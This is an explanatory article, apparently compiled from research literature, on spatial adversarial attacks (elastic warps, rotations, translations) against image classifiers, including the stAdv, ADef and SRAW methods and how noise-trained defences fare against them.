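# Elastic warps, rotations and translations as attacks on image classifiers

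## How moving an image's pixels differs from adding noise

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier return a wrong label. Most researchers create one by adding a faint pattern of noise to the pixel values of a picture that the network labels correctly. A spatial attack instead moves those values by slightly bending the picture, turning it or sliding it sideways. A person may find both changes equally harmless, but they score very differently on the usual measure of an attack's size, and a defence built against noise may give little protection against a warp.

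The experiments repeatedly use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### Attacks on pixel values

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies what the classifier is robust against. Security researchers specify this with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for having one even where no real attacker exists, because without it no experiment could contradict the claim of robustness. The attacker's goal may be untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do, or targeted at one particular wrong label. In the white-box setting the attacker can use the network's internals to compute an attack,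 while in the black-box setting the attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs. The budget is the largest change the threat model allows.

For noise, the budget is a limit on a norm. Write the noise as a list r with one number for each pixel and colour channel. Its Lp norm is

‖r‖p = (Σ |r_j|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The L∞ norm is the largest single |r_j|. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the common L∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 may change every value in the picture, but none by more than about 3% of the range.

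Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed perturbations. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over pictures. The inner maximum is the attack. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

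x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) ).

The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, which pulls any value that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit. The attacker repeats this for several steps. The outer minimum is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of the training pictures, recomputed against its current weights. With a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps per training picture, the resulting CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of untouched test pictures correctly and 45.8% of pictures under a 20-step attack. Ordinary training of the same design gave 95.2% on untouched pictures.

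Those figures are out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks, and the most robust CIFAR-10 entry at the same budget had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. That is a large gain, although the best ordinary network is still 5.9 points more accurate on clean images. All four rankings in the comparison use an Lp budget and come from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because Lp noise and common image corruptions may not represent every realistic threat.

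Researchers score attacks in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the network still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked pictures that end up with a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, with the chosen one. If an untargeted attack is run only on pictures that the network originally labelled correctly, either score can be calculated from the other and the clean accuracy. For example, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 45%. This doesn't work for targeted success rates, since a picture that misses its target label may still have a wrong one. Both scores also depend on how well the attack searches for changes that cause errors, and a weak search makes a network look safer than it is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams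 and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 early defence proposals for which later work showed that this had happened.

### Warps and interpolation

A warp needs a different description. Let u be a position in the new picture and τ(u) a displacement vector for that position. The warped picture is

x'(u) = x(u + τ(u)).

Each pixel in the new image takes its value from a displaced point in the original. The displacements for all the pixels form the flow field, τ. Because τ points from the new image to the original, a field that samples one pixel to the right everywhere shifts the content one pixel to the left. In a translation τ is constant, in a rotation its magnitude grows with distance from the centre, and in an elastic warp it varies smoothly across the image.

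The point u + τ(u) usually falls between pixels, and the standard method for computing its value is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding values. Suppose the two upper neighbours have values 10 and 20, the two lower ones have values 30 and 40, and the point lies a quarter of the way across and halfway down. A quarter of the way from 10 to 20 is 12.5, and a quarter of the way from 30 to 40 is 32.5. The new pixel's value is halfway between those two, 22.5.

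Interpolation also lets an attacker calculate how a pixel's value changes as its sampling point moves. In this example, moving the point right raises the value by 10 per pixel of travel, and moving it down raises the value by 20. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) worked out these derivatives in *Spatial Transformer Networks* for a network component that learns to straighten and crop its own input. An attacker can use the same derivatives to calculate how the displacements affect the loss, and so improve a warp by gradient steps much as PGD improves noise.

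A warp computes each new pixel value by averaging old ones, so the result always stays within the range of the values around the sampling point. This means a warp cannot add a speckle to a clear sky, whereas noise can. So neither kind of attack can make all the changes that the other can.

### A small warp measured as noise

A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 crosses an edge from black to white, and the white continues to the right. Sampling the row half a pixel to the right replaces each value with the average of itself and its right neighbor, which gives 0, 0.5, 1, 1. The second value has changed by 0.5, so this barely visible shift has an L∞ size of 0.5, about sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255 on added noise.

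A small shift can also produce a large change in the L2 norm. In a greyscale image 32 pixels tall with one black-to-white edge running from top to bottom, shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes 32 values by 1 each. The L2 norm of that change is √32, or about 5.7, while the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

Small deformations of photographs also produce large changes in pixel values. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) searched for small deformations that change a classifier's answer. In their successful attacks on two ImageNet networks, the largest displacement averaged a little under 0.6 pixels, but the largest change in a pixel value averaged about 0.2, some 25 times the customary L∞ budget for ImageNet at the time (2/255). On MNIST, displacements of just over one pixel came with value changes of about 0.75, against customary budgets of 0.1 to 0.3. As Engstrom,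 Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, two images can look alike without being close in an Lp norm, although closeness in an Lp norm does imply that they look alike.

A first-order approximation shows where the large numbers come from. For small displacements,

x'(u) − x(u) ≈ ∇x(u) · τ(u).

Moving an image's pixels changes the value at each pixel by roughly the image gradient there (the change in brightness per pixel) times the displacement along the gradient. In a patch of sky that brightens by 0.01 per pixel, a three-pixel shift changes values by only 0.03, just within a per-pixel limit of 8/255. At an edge that goes from black to white within one pixel, a displacement of about a thirtieth of a pixel reaches that limit.

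If a network classifies a picture correctly under every noise pattern within 8/255, it also withstands every warp that changes the picture's pixel values by at most 8/255, because the network receives only pixel values and such a warp is equivalent to one of those noise patterns. Warps of smooth regions and tiny displacements meet this condition. Displacing a sharp edge usually breaks it, and because the L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, one such edge takes the whole picture outside the guarantee. Gradient-based attacks also tend to displace edges. Alaifari and colleagues point out that the image gradient is a factor in the formula for their flow field, which concentrates the displacement at edges.

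A network may still classify warped images correctly outside the guarantee. Training against noise might have taught it features that survive bending, but whether it did cannot be determined by arithmetic. The gradient approximation also has limits. A pixel in a flat region three pixels from an edge has a gradient of zero, but a displacement of four pixels can replace its value with one from the other side of the edge. Conversely, a pattern of stripes that repeats every four pixels has steep gradients, but a shift of exactly four pixels leaves it unchanged.

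### How to limit a warp

Because Lp norms measure warps poorly, researchers limit the flow field instead. They have done this in three ways, and attack results under different limits are not directly comparable.

The most direct limit is on the largest displacement, the maximum over all pixels of the length of τ(u). Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. This limit barely restricts how rough the displacement field can be. Two neighbouring pixels may each move 3 pixels in opposite directions, and a field like that scrambles a picture more than it bends it. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, show that moving every pixel independently by at most one pixel can produce a blocky image that is clearly different from the original.

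To limit scrambling, Ruoss and colleagues cap roughness, requiring the displacements of adjacent pixels to differ by at most some amount γ in each coordinate. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) instead penalizes uneven displacement without setting a fixed cap. Limiting roughness alone doesn't limit how far pixels move. A uniform shift has zero roughness at any distance, so the picture could slide out of the frame without breaking the limit. Small differences also add up: with γ = 0.1, the displacements at the two ends of a 32-pixel row can differ by about 3 pixels. Ruoss and colleagues therefore cap both displacement and roughness.

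Engstrom and colleagues set ranges for a rotation angle and two shifts instead of using a flow field. On CIFAR-10 they allow rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels each way, roughly a tenth of the image's width. With only three parameters, an attacker can try a grid of combinations. Individual pixels may still move far. A corner of a CIFAR-10 image is about 22 pixels from the centre, so a 30-degree rotation moves it by about 11. The threat model also leaves out local bending, so a network that withstands every rotation and shift in the range may still fail on a gentle ripple.

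### Early history

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) with first observing that small rotations and translations fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard asked how far an image must be transformed before a classifier changes its label, which requires a way to compare different transformations, such as a shift and a rotation. L2 distance between the images is unsuitable because once an object has moved far enough to stop overlapping its old position, a slight further shift and a large rotation can be equally distant from the original. Fawzi and Frossard instead used geodesic distance, which adds up the small L2 changes as the image is gradually deformed and takes the shortest such route. A classifier's invariance score for an image is the length of the shortest route to a changed label, divided by the image's L2 norm.

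To find that route, they laid a grid over the possible transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9 degrees for rotations. The Fast Marching algorithm, which is related to the shortest-path methods in route planners, works outwards from the untransformed picture in order of increasing distance and stops at the first grid point where the label changes.

On MNIST, a convolutional network scored 1.7 for invariance to translations. A classifier built on scattering transforms, which are fixed filters designed to tolerate deformation, scored 2.1. Their test errors were almost identical, at 0.7% and 0.8%, so accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to invariance. Adding transformed copies of the training pictures raised the score of a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, by around 50%, to above that of the convolutional network trained without such copies.

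Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10, where Fawzi and Frossard tested networks of one, two and three layers and found that invariance rose with depth. Adding the third layer raised invariance strongly, though it cut the test error only from 25.0% to 22.7%. Even so, for images with average or lower scores, the transformed version that changed the three-layer network's answer was hardly distinguishable from the original. These networks were small and inaccurate by later standards, so the experiment shows that the weakness existed but not how severe it would be in better networks. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) applied the geodesic measure to deeper networks and added a second score for random transformations, based on how often they cause an error at a given distance. A network that does well on random transformations can still do badly on the worst one.

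Gilmer and colleagues gave a different reason to look beyond noise. They found that people who attack real systems rarely keep within an Lp budget. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that matches the video against the original, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate odd cropping or footage of a television screen. A saboteur who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Neither change has to be invisible, and only the stream has to preserve the content. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. They added that Lp norms are also a poor measure of visibility, since a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any Lp norm.

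The argument also applies to some spatial attacks. A real-world attacker has no more reason to use an elastic warp too small to notice than to use faint noise. The argument is weaker against rotations and shifts, because they preserve the image's content without having to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues call them a good start on a neglected class of changes.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, dissented on part of this in the paper. Gilmer and colleagues held that a defence that raises the error rate on ordinary pictures should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow replied that ordinary test pictures may not resemble the conditions a system meets in use, and that for security it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and reuse it against other networks. Goodfellow also defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might later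 be relevant to security. In an earlier paper, Goodfellow and two co-authors had proposed Lp-bounded noise as an easily scored toy problem, hoping its solution would generalise to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that by 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly on the Lp measure and did not seem to generalise to other threat models.

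## The flow-field attack of Xiao and colleagues, 2018

Xiao and colleagues presented the stAdv attack (short for "spatially transformed adversarial examples") at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018. stAdv gives every pixel its own displacement vector, so in principle it can produce any warp, from a rotation of the whole picture to a ripple in one corner. Xiao and colleagues tried it first on ordinary networks and then on networks trained against pixel noise, an early test of whether such training carries over to other threat models.

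### Computing the warp

For a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the flow field has 1,024 vectors, or 2,048 numbers. The attacker picks a target class t and looks for the flow field f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f).

The first term measures how far the network is from classifying the image as t, and the second measures how uneven the flow field is. Xiao and colleagues set τ, the weight of the second term, to 0.05 in their main experiments.

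The first term uses the network's logits, the raw scores that it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. With g_i for the score of class i and x' for the warped picture,

L_adv = max( max over i ≠ t of g_i(x') − g_t(x'), κ ).

The constant κ controls how confident the network has to be in the wrong answer, and Xiao and colleagues set it to 0. Suppose the attacker wants a handwritten 0 to be classified as a 2, and the network gives "0" a score of 9, "2" a score of 4 and every other digit a lower score. The first term is 5. It shrinks as the score for "2" catches up and stays at 0 once "2" has the highest score. From then on only the second term can improve, so the search smooths the field until more smoothing would lose the target label. If the penalty is too heavy, the search may settle on a smooth field that never reaches the target.

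In each round the attacker warps the picture by bilinear interpolation, runs the network on it, and uses the derivatives of the interpolation to work out how each displacement affects the total. A solver called L-BFGS then updates the field. Plain gradient descent uses only the current slope, but L-BFGS also estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over recent steps. This lets it take better-aimed steps without storing a full curvature matrix, which would have over four million entries for a CIFAR-10 flow field. A backtracking line search shortens any step that doesn't reduce the total enough.

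### A penalty without a limit

Xiao and colleagues' second term is a total variation, a measure that comes from image denoising. It adds up the differences between the displacements of adjacent pixels:

L_flow(f) = Σ_p Σ_(q next to p) √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ).

Δu and Δv are the horizontal and vertical parts of a pixel's displacement. Adding the same vector to every displacement leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a uniform shift of any length adds nothing to the penalty, just as it adds nothing to the roughness when roughness is capped.

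The formula heavily penalizes other transformations of the whole picture. When a picture turns by an angle θ, the displacements of adjacent pixels differ by 2 sin(θ/2) pixels, or about 0.017 for one degree. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,984 adjacent pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, so a one-degree rotation has a total variation of about 69 and adds about 3.5 to the objective at τ = 0.05. Moving an 8 by 8 block by a full pixel while everything around it stays still adds slightly less, 3.2, because only the pairs along the block's border contribute. The formula also penalizes sharp and gradual changes equally, so along a row of pixels, one jump of a whole pixel adds as much as ten steps of a tenth.

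### Ordinary networks and human judges

stAdv almost always made undefended networks predict the target class. Its success rate was at least 99.95% on three small MNIST networks, which Xiao and colleagues called A, B and C. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 99.56% for a ResNet-32 and 98.84% for a much larger wide ResNet-34. Each of the five networks classified 93% to 99% of unmodified images correctly.

To test whether people notice the warps, Xiao and colleagues recruited 93 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed an ImageNet-style picture beside its attacked version for two seconds, and the worker then chose the more realistic one. The workers chose the attacked picture in 47.01% of 2,740 trials. If the pictures were indistinguishable, the expected figure would be 50%. Over that many trials, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about two points, so the workers probably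 did see a difference sometimes.

A picture can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original, and two later studies tested whether people notice the difference. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, gave 77 people unlimited time to say whether a second picture was the same as the first or a slightly distorted version of it. They called 50.51% of the stAdv pictures the same, compared with 87.01% when the two pictures were identical. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, tested more than 20 viewers, who could zoom in for up to 100 seconds per picture and picked out over 90% of the stAdv images.

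Both groups were promoting rival attacks of their own, and their versions of stAdv differed in strength. On pictures from the same competition set, LPIPS, a distance between images computed by a neural network and calibrated against human judgements, averaged 0.021 for Aydin and colleagues' stAdv images and 0.16 for Liu and colleagues'. The networks under attack differed too, but a more than sevenfold gap suggests that the two groups ran stAdv with very different amounts of distortion. The human results therefore apply only to particular settings of the attack. At the 2018 settings, a person glancing at a picture for two seconds would usually miss the change.

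### Networks trained against noise

Xiao and colleagues then tested stAdv on defended networks. They trained each of their five designs in three ways: on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget; on FGSM-type examples computed against other networks (ensemble adversarial training); and on PGD examples. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They compared stAdv with two pixel attacks, FGSM and the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which searches for the smallest noise that produces the target label. The table shows the attack success rates under PGD training, with stAdv's rate on the undefended network for reference.

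| Network | stAdv, no defence | FGSM, PGD-trained | C&W, PGD-trained | stAdv, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 99.95% | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST B | 99.98% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST C | 100.00% | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 99.56% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10 wide ResNet-34 | 98.84% | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

Across all three kinds of training, stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of pictures and the pixel attacks on at most 22.8%. Xiao and colleagues overstate the difference in their text. They write that the defences held the pixel attacks below 10%, but 8 of the 30 entries for those attacks are 10% or more, all of them on CIFAR-10. They also write that stAdv stayed above 30% under every defence, but three of its 15 entries are between 28% and 30%. The gap between stAdv and the pixel attacks is still large in every row.

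Xiao and colleagues say they generated the examples in the white-box setting, against the five original designs, and then tested the defences "against these samples". That wording suggests they computed each warp or noise pattern on the undefended network and then showed the finished picture to the defended one. Such an experiment measures transfer, meaning how well an attack on one network works on another, and is an easier test for the defended network than a direct attack.

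The numbers point the same way. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 12.7% of untouched pictures and more than half of them under a direct 20-step attack with the same budget. C&W's 13.9% on the PGD-trained wide ResNet-34 is close to the first of these figures and far from the second. (If Xiao and colleagues counted only pictures that received the target label, the comparison is less telling, since a specific wrong label is harder to produce.)

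Another of their experiments shows how much this choice can matter. They blurred the attacked pictures with a 3 by 3 averaging filter before classification, which restored accuracy to between 45% and 80%, depending on the network. When they attacked the network and blur together, stAdv succeeded almost every time. An attacker who worked directly against the adversarially trained networks might likewise have done much better than 28% to 50%. So the 2018 table is evidence that warps transfer to noise-trained networks better than small noise does, but it doesn't measure how well those networks resist warps designed against them.

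Aydin and colleagues report that they attacked the defended networks directly and got the opposite ranking. On a PGD-trained ResNet-50, C&W fooled the network on 68% of pictures and stAdv on 27%. The figures were 66% and 30% on an FGSM-trained one, and 91% and 74% on one with ensemble training. Taken at face value, these results would make stAdv the weaker attack on noise-trained networks, but they depend on a re-implementation of stAdv and on an uneven comparison that also affects the original table.

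### Success under a penalty and under a budget

When an attack has a hard budget, its success rate is measured for changes up to a known size. A larger budget can only make more pictures vulnerable, so researchers can plot success against budget and compare networks at any point on the curve. stAdv has no budget, so its success rate is the share of pictures for which the search ended at the target label, whatever the size of the warp. The weight τ affects both the success rate and the size of the warp.

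A uniform displacement of 40 pixels incurs no penalty, even though it moves a CIFAR-10 picture entirely out of its frame. If the code fills the gap with black, the network receives the same black square every time and gives it the same label. An untargeted attack then counts as successful on every picture outside that class, which is nine-tenths of the test set. The objective allows this, and Xiao and colleagues' pictures look nothing like it only because of how their search behaved.

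Failures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. stAdv failed on 73% of pictures against Aydin and colleagues' PGD-trained network, but a warp that fools the network may still exist at a slightly higher penalty. Aydin and colleagues give 8/255 as the budget for their test, but a limit on pixel values can't be applied to a flow field in any natural way. Neither they nor Xiao and colleagues compared the attacks at equal distortion, so both rankings can be correct for their own settings.

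Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, objected that the right weight for stAdv's penalty may differ from one dataset to another, which leaves the size of the distortion unclear. They replaced the penalty with a hard cap of 0.1 on the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring displacements and used it for a universal attack, in which a single flow field is meant to fool the network on every picture. Combined with universal noise of 0.03, the field fooled a VGG19 network on 86.86% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 84.25% for their stronger noise of 0.04 alone. Like the roughness cap of Ruoss and colleagues, this cap needs a separate limit on displacement itself to rule out large uniform shifts.

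### Where the pixels move

Xiao and colleagues plotted some of their flow fields and found the longest displacements near edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, whether the target class was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat. They described the warps as smooth and compared those on digits to natural variation in handwriting.

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, describe the attack differently, based on attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. They think it mostly rearranges pixels within small regions where the colour changes abruptly, whatever the value of τ, and does not alter the shapes of objects. At high resolution the result looks like a patch of blur. They suggest this happens because rearranging pixels near a strong colour change is already enough to change the network's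 answer, and because the search has no parameters, such as a rotation angle, to steer it towards a shape change.

The evidence of Sun and colleagues is visual, but an appendix by Xiao and colleagues allows a rough check. For each dataset, it lists the root-mean-square displacement and the equivalent figure for differences between neighbouring pixels. Assuming four neighbours per pixel, the typical difference between two adjacent displacements was about 8% of the typical displacement on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on the ImageNet-style pictures. Unrelated vectors would give about 141%. The digits evidently moved largely as one piece, while adjacent pixels in the photographs often moved in noticeably different ways. The figures therefore support Sun and colleagues much better on photographs than on digits. For this appendix, Xiao and colleagues searched for the best penalty weight between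 0.0005 and 0.05, so some of the fields come from a weaker penalty than the one in the main experiments.

The objective partly explains this. When τ is very small, neighbouring pixels can move almost independently, and the displacements that change pixel values most are those at edges. When τ is large, neighbours do move together, but turning or stretching the whole picture adds a larger penalty than moving a few patches. The objective therefore favours local changes in both cases, except over a plain shift of the whole picture. A network that withstands stAdv may still misclassify an object that is rotated by 20 degrees, so researchers have to test for rotation separately.

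### Less visible flow fields

Much of the later work tried to make the warps harder to see. Aydin and colleagues applied the flow field to an image's two colour channels but not to its brightness, because people notice errors in brightness more easily than errors in colour. Their attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of pictures, about as often as stAdv. Viewers called 77.53% of its competition images unchanged.

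Liu and colleagues confined the flow to the most prominent object in the picture, which a separate network picks out, and set a small limit on the size of the flow. Their program enlarges the region when the attack keeps failing and adjusts the limit during the search. The attack succeeded on 99.86% to 100% of pictures across five ImageNet networks, and viewers judged about 89% of the results to be unmodified. As with stAdv, the success rate was not measured under a fixed budget, because the allowed region can grow until the attack works.

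ADef, a 2018 attack by Alaifari and colleagues, moves pixels individually as stAdv does, but builds up its field by a different rule.

### Warping radar images

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to radar images and sets hard limits on the warp from the start. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that a moving antenna records, and military analysts use classifiers to identify the vehicles in such images. A vehicle appears as a few bright points on a speckled background. Zhang, Qin and colleagues argue that these classifiers rely too heavily on the background, citing heat maps in which the network's attention falls mostly outside the vehicle. Their attack, Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping (SRAW), therefore warps the background more than the vehicle.

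SRAW does not give each pixel its own vector. It divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid and puts a control point at the centre of each cell, so the attacker has only nine displacements, or 18 numbers, to choose. A thin-plate spline fills in the rest. It computes the new horizontal coordinate of a point (u, v) as

a₁ + a_u·u + a_v·v + Σ_i w_i · U(distance from (u, v) to control point i), with U(r) = r² ln r,

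and the vertical coordinate by a second formula of the same kind. The first three terms can shift, turn and stretch the whole image, and the sum adds smooth bending around the control points. Solving a small system of linear equations gives the coefficients that carry each control point to its chosen place. Such a field can't scramble individual pixels as stAdv's can, because nine points are too few to describe a scramble.

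The attack is PGD applied to control points instead of pixel values. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the nine displacements, averages it over several warped copies to reduce noise, adds momentum from earlier steps and moves the points in the direction that raises the loss. A projection then pulls back any point that has gone too far. The limit is tight for the central point, which covers the vehicle, and looser for the eight background points.

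Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested SRAW on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten vehicle types, against eight networks with clean accuracies from 96% to nearly 100%. With full access to the network, SRAW changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 78.62% of images on average. The best of eight other attacks reached 74.11%, and PGD reached 72.95%. SRAW had the highest success rate on every network, but its lead was less than three percentage points on six of them.

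The pixel attacks' success rates of around 70% look low, since PGD and C&W both fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 100% of pictures in Aydin and colleagues' experiments. The gap suggests tight limits or an incomplete search, and a different noise budget could change the ranking of the attacks. The image-quality scores are mixed. SRAW had the best LPIPS, 0.293 against 0.344 for PGD, but PGD had a better signal-to-noise ratio. Zhang, Qin and colleagues did not ask human analysts whether they could spot the warps.

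The tests of defences on a ResNet say more about the difference between warps and noise:

| Defence | PGD | SRAW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.13% | 81.73% |
| PGD-based adversarial training | 48.33% | 62.95% |
| Randomized smoothing | 77.04% | 79.65% |
| JPEG compression | 46.24% | 78.60% |

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, did little against either attack. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, weakened PGD by 33 points but SRAW by only 3, as expected, since SRAW adds no fine pattern. Adversarial training weakened PGD by 31 points and SRAW by 19, so training against noise protected these networks from the warp about three-fifths as much as from the attack they had trained on. Zhang, Qin and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attacks against each defended network. If they did not, the protection may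 be smaller than it looks.

The attack is still digital. To warp a radar image in the field, an attacker would have to alter the radar echoes, and Zhang, Qin and colleagues mention deceptive jamming as one possible way to do this. SRAW also needs a clear division between object and background, which the fixed grid provides only when the vehicle is in the middle of the image.

### Other flow fields of 2026

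Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, built displacement fields shaped like the wrinkles in a creased poster or cloth. They add up decaying ripples at three scales to get an imaginary height for every point of the picture, then displace each pixel in proportion to the local slope. The attacker can't see inside the network, so they use a genetic algorithm to search for better wrinkle settings, with at most 350 trials per picture. They attacked four versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. On 300 photographs of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 93–98% to 42–66%.

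The attack also shades the wrinkles, so those accuracy figures reflect the combined effect of the warp and the shading. In the deepest creases, it multiplies the brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 0.8, a change far outside any usual pixel budget. The wrinkled pictures also fooled models that the attacker had not worked on. LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model, answered 68% of questions correctly about the clean photographs and 45% about the wrinkled ones.

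Other researchers now use adversarial flow fields as tools. *AutoFFS* (2026) helps plan facial feminization surgery by deforming a patient's scan until a group of classifiers assigns it to the target class. The warp then serves as a suggestion for the surgeon. Smoothness matters more here than in an attack, and one of the method's two penalties is a bending energy, which adds up squared second derivatives of the displacement. This penalty is zero for shifts, rotations and uniform stretches but very large for sharp local jumps, so it favors nearly the opposite kinds of warp from stAdv.

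In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), a second network learns to produce harmful flow fields while the main model trains to outline objects. A warp can move a dog's outline even when the label "dog" stays correct, so the training program applies the same field to the correct outline before it computes the loss.

Warps can also help noise attacks. An attacker who can't inspect the target network may compute noise on a substitute network, using many transformed copies of the picture so that the noise is less specific to the substitute. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares transformations for this purpose. Changes of perspective, which keep straight lines straight, had an average success rate of 80.7%, and both thin-plate splines and elastic warps did worse at every strength tried.

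## The ADef deformation attack and networks trained on pixel noise

Unlike stAdv, ADef has no penalty weight to tune. The attacker repeatedly calculates and applies the smallest flow field that should make a wrong label score as high as the right one, stopping once the network's answer changes. ADef first appeared in Gauksson's 2017 master's thesis. When Alaifari and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, networks trained against pixel noise resisted it better than networks trained against ADef itself.

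### Deriving the step

Let F_i(x) be the network's score for class i, l the correct label and k a wrong one. Here τ is the flow field again, not stAdv's penalty weight, and x^τ is the picture after the warp. The score gap is

g(τ) = F_k(x^τ) − F_l(x^τ).

The gap is negative while the network prefers l to k, and the attacker wants to raise it to zero or above. For small displacements it changes almost linearly:

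g(τ) ≈ g(0) + Σ_p d(p) · τ(p).

The vector d(p) holds two derivatives, which give the rate at which the gap grows as the sampling point of pixel p moves horizontally and vertically. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

Σ_p d(p) · τ(p) = −g(0).

This is a single equation, but the flow field of a picture 299 pixels square has 178,802 unknown numbers, so infinitely many fields satisfy it. ADef uses the least-squares solution, the field with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

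τ(p) = −g(0) · d(p) / Σ_q |d(q)|².

Each pixel moves in the direction that raises the gap fastest, and pixels with more influence on the gap move further.

Suppose the gap is −2 and only two pixels affect it, with derivative vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1). The squared lengths add up to 10, so the formula multiplies each vector by 2/10, giving displacements of (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.2). Moving the first pixel raises the gap by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and moving the second raises it by 0.2, bringing it to 0. Moving the second pixel alone would require a displacement of 2.

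The least-squares field does not minimize the maximum displacement. In the example, moving both pixels by 0.5 would also close the gap. Since Alaifari and colleagues judge success by the maximum displacement, an attack designed to minimize it could do somewhat better than ADef.

ADef takes its step formula from DeepFool, an earlier attack that adds noise to pixel values. DeepFool divides the score gap by the squared length of the gap's gradient with respect to the pixel values, while ADef uses the gradient with respect to the displacements (Alberti, 2019, *Adversarial deformations for DNNs*).

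The linear approximation is inexact, so one step is rarely enough. The attacker warps the image, recomputes the derivatives on the result and repeats. At each step, the attacker can calculate a separate field for each of several wrong labels and apply the one with the smallest maximum displacement. Alaifari and colleagues considered all nine wrong labels on MNIST, but only the second-ranked label on ImageNet. Each step is calculated to produce a tie between two labels, so the search can converge to the decision boundary without crossing it. When that happened, Alaifari's team scaled up the total field by 20% on MNIST and 10% on ImageNet.

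### Smoothing the field

Nothing so far makes neighbouring pixels move together. Alaifari and colleagues add a Gaussian filter, S, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors around it, with weights that fall off with distance. If α = S(d) is the filtered set of derivative vectors, the smoothed field is

τ = −g(0) · S(α) / Σ_q |α(q)|².

The formula applies the filter twice and still closes the gap to first order, whereas simply blurring the finished field would usually leave part of the gap open. This works because the filter is symmetric, meaning one pixel has the same weight in its neighbour's average as the neighbour has in its own. The sum of d · S(α) therefore equals the sum of S(d) · α, which is Σ|α|², and that cancels the denominator.

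In the two-pixel example, suppose the filter replaces each vector with three quarters of itself plus a quarter of the other. The displacements become (0.6, 0.12) and (0.36, 0.2). They now point in more similar directions, and 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 is still 2.

### Why the displacements gather at edges

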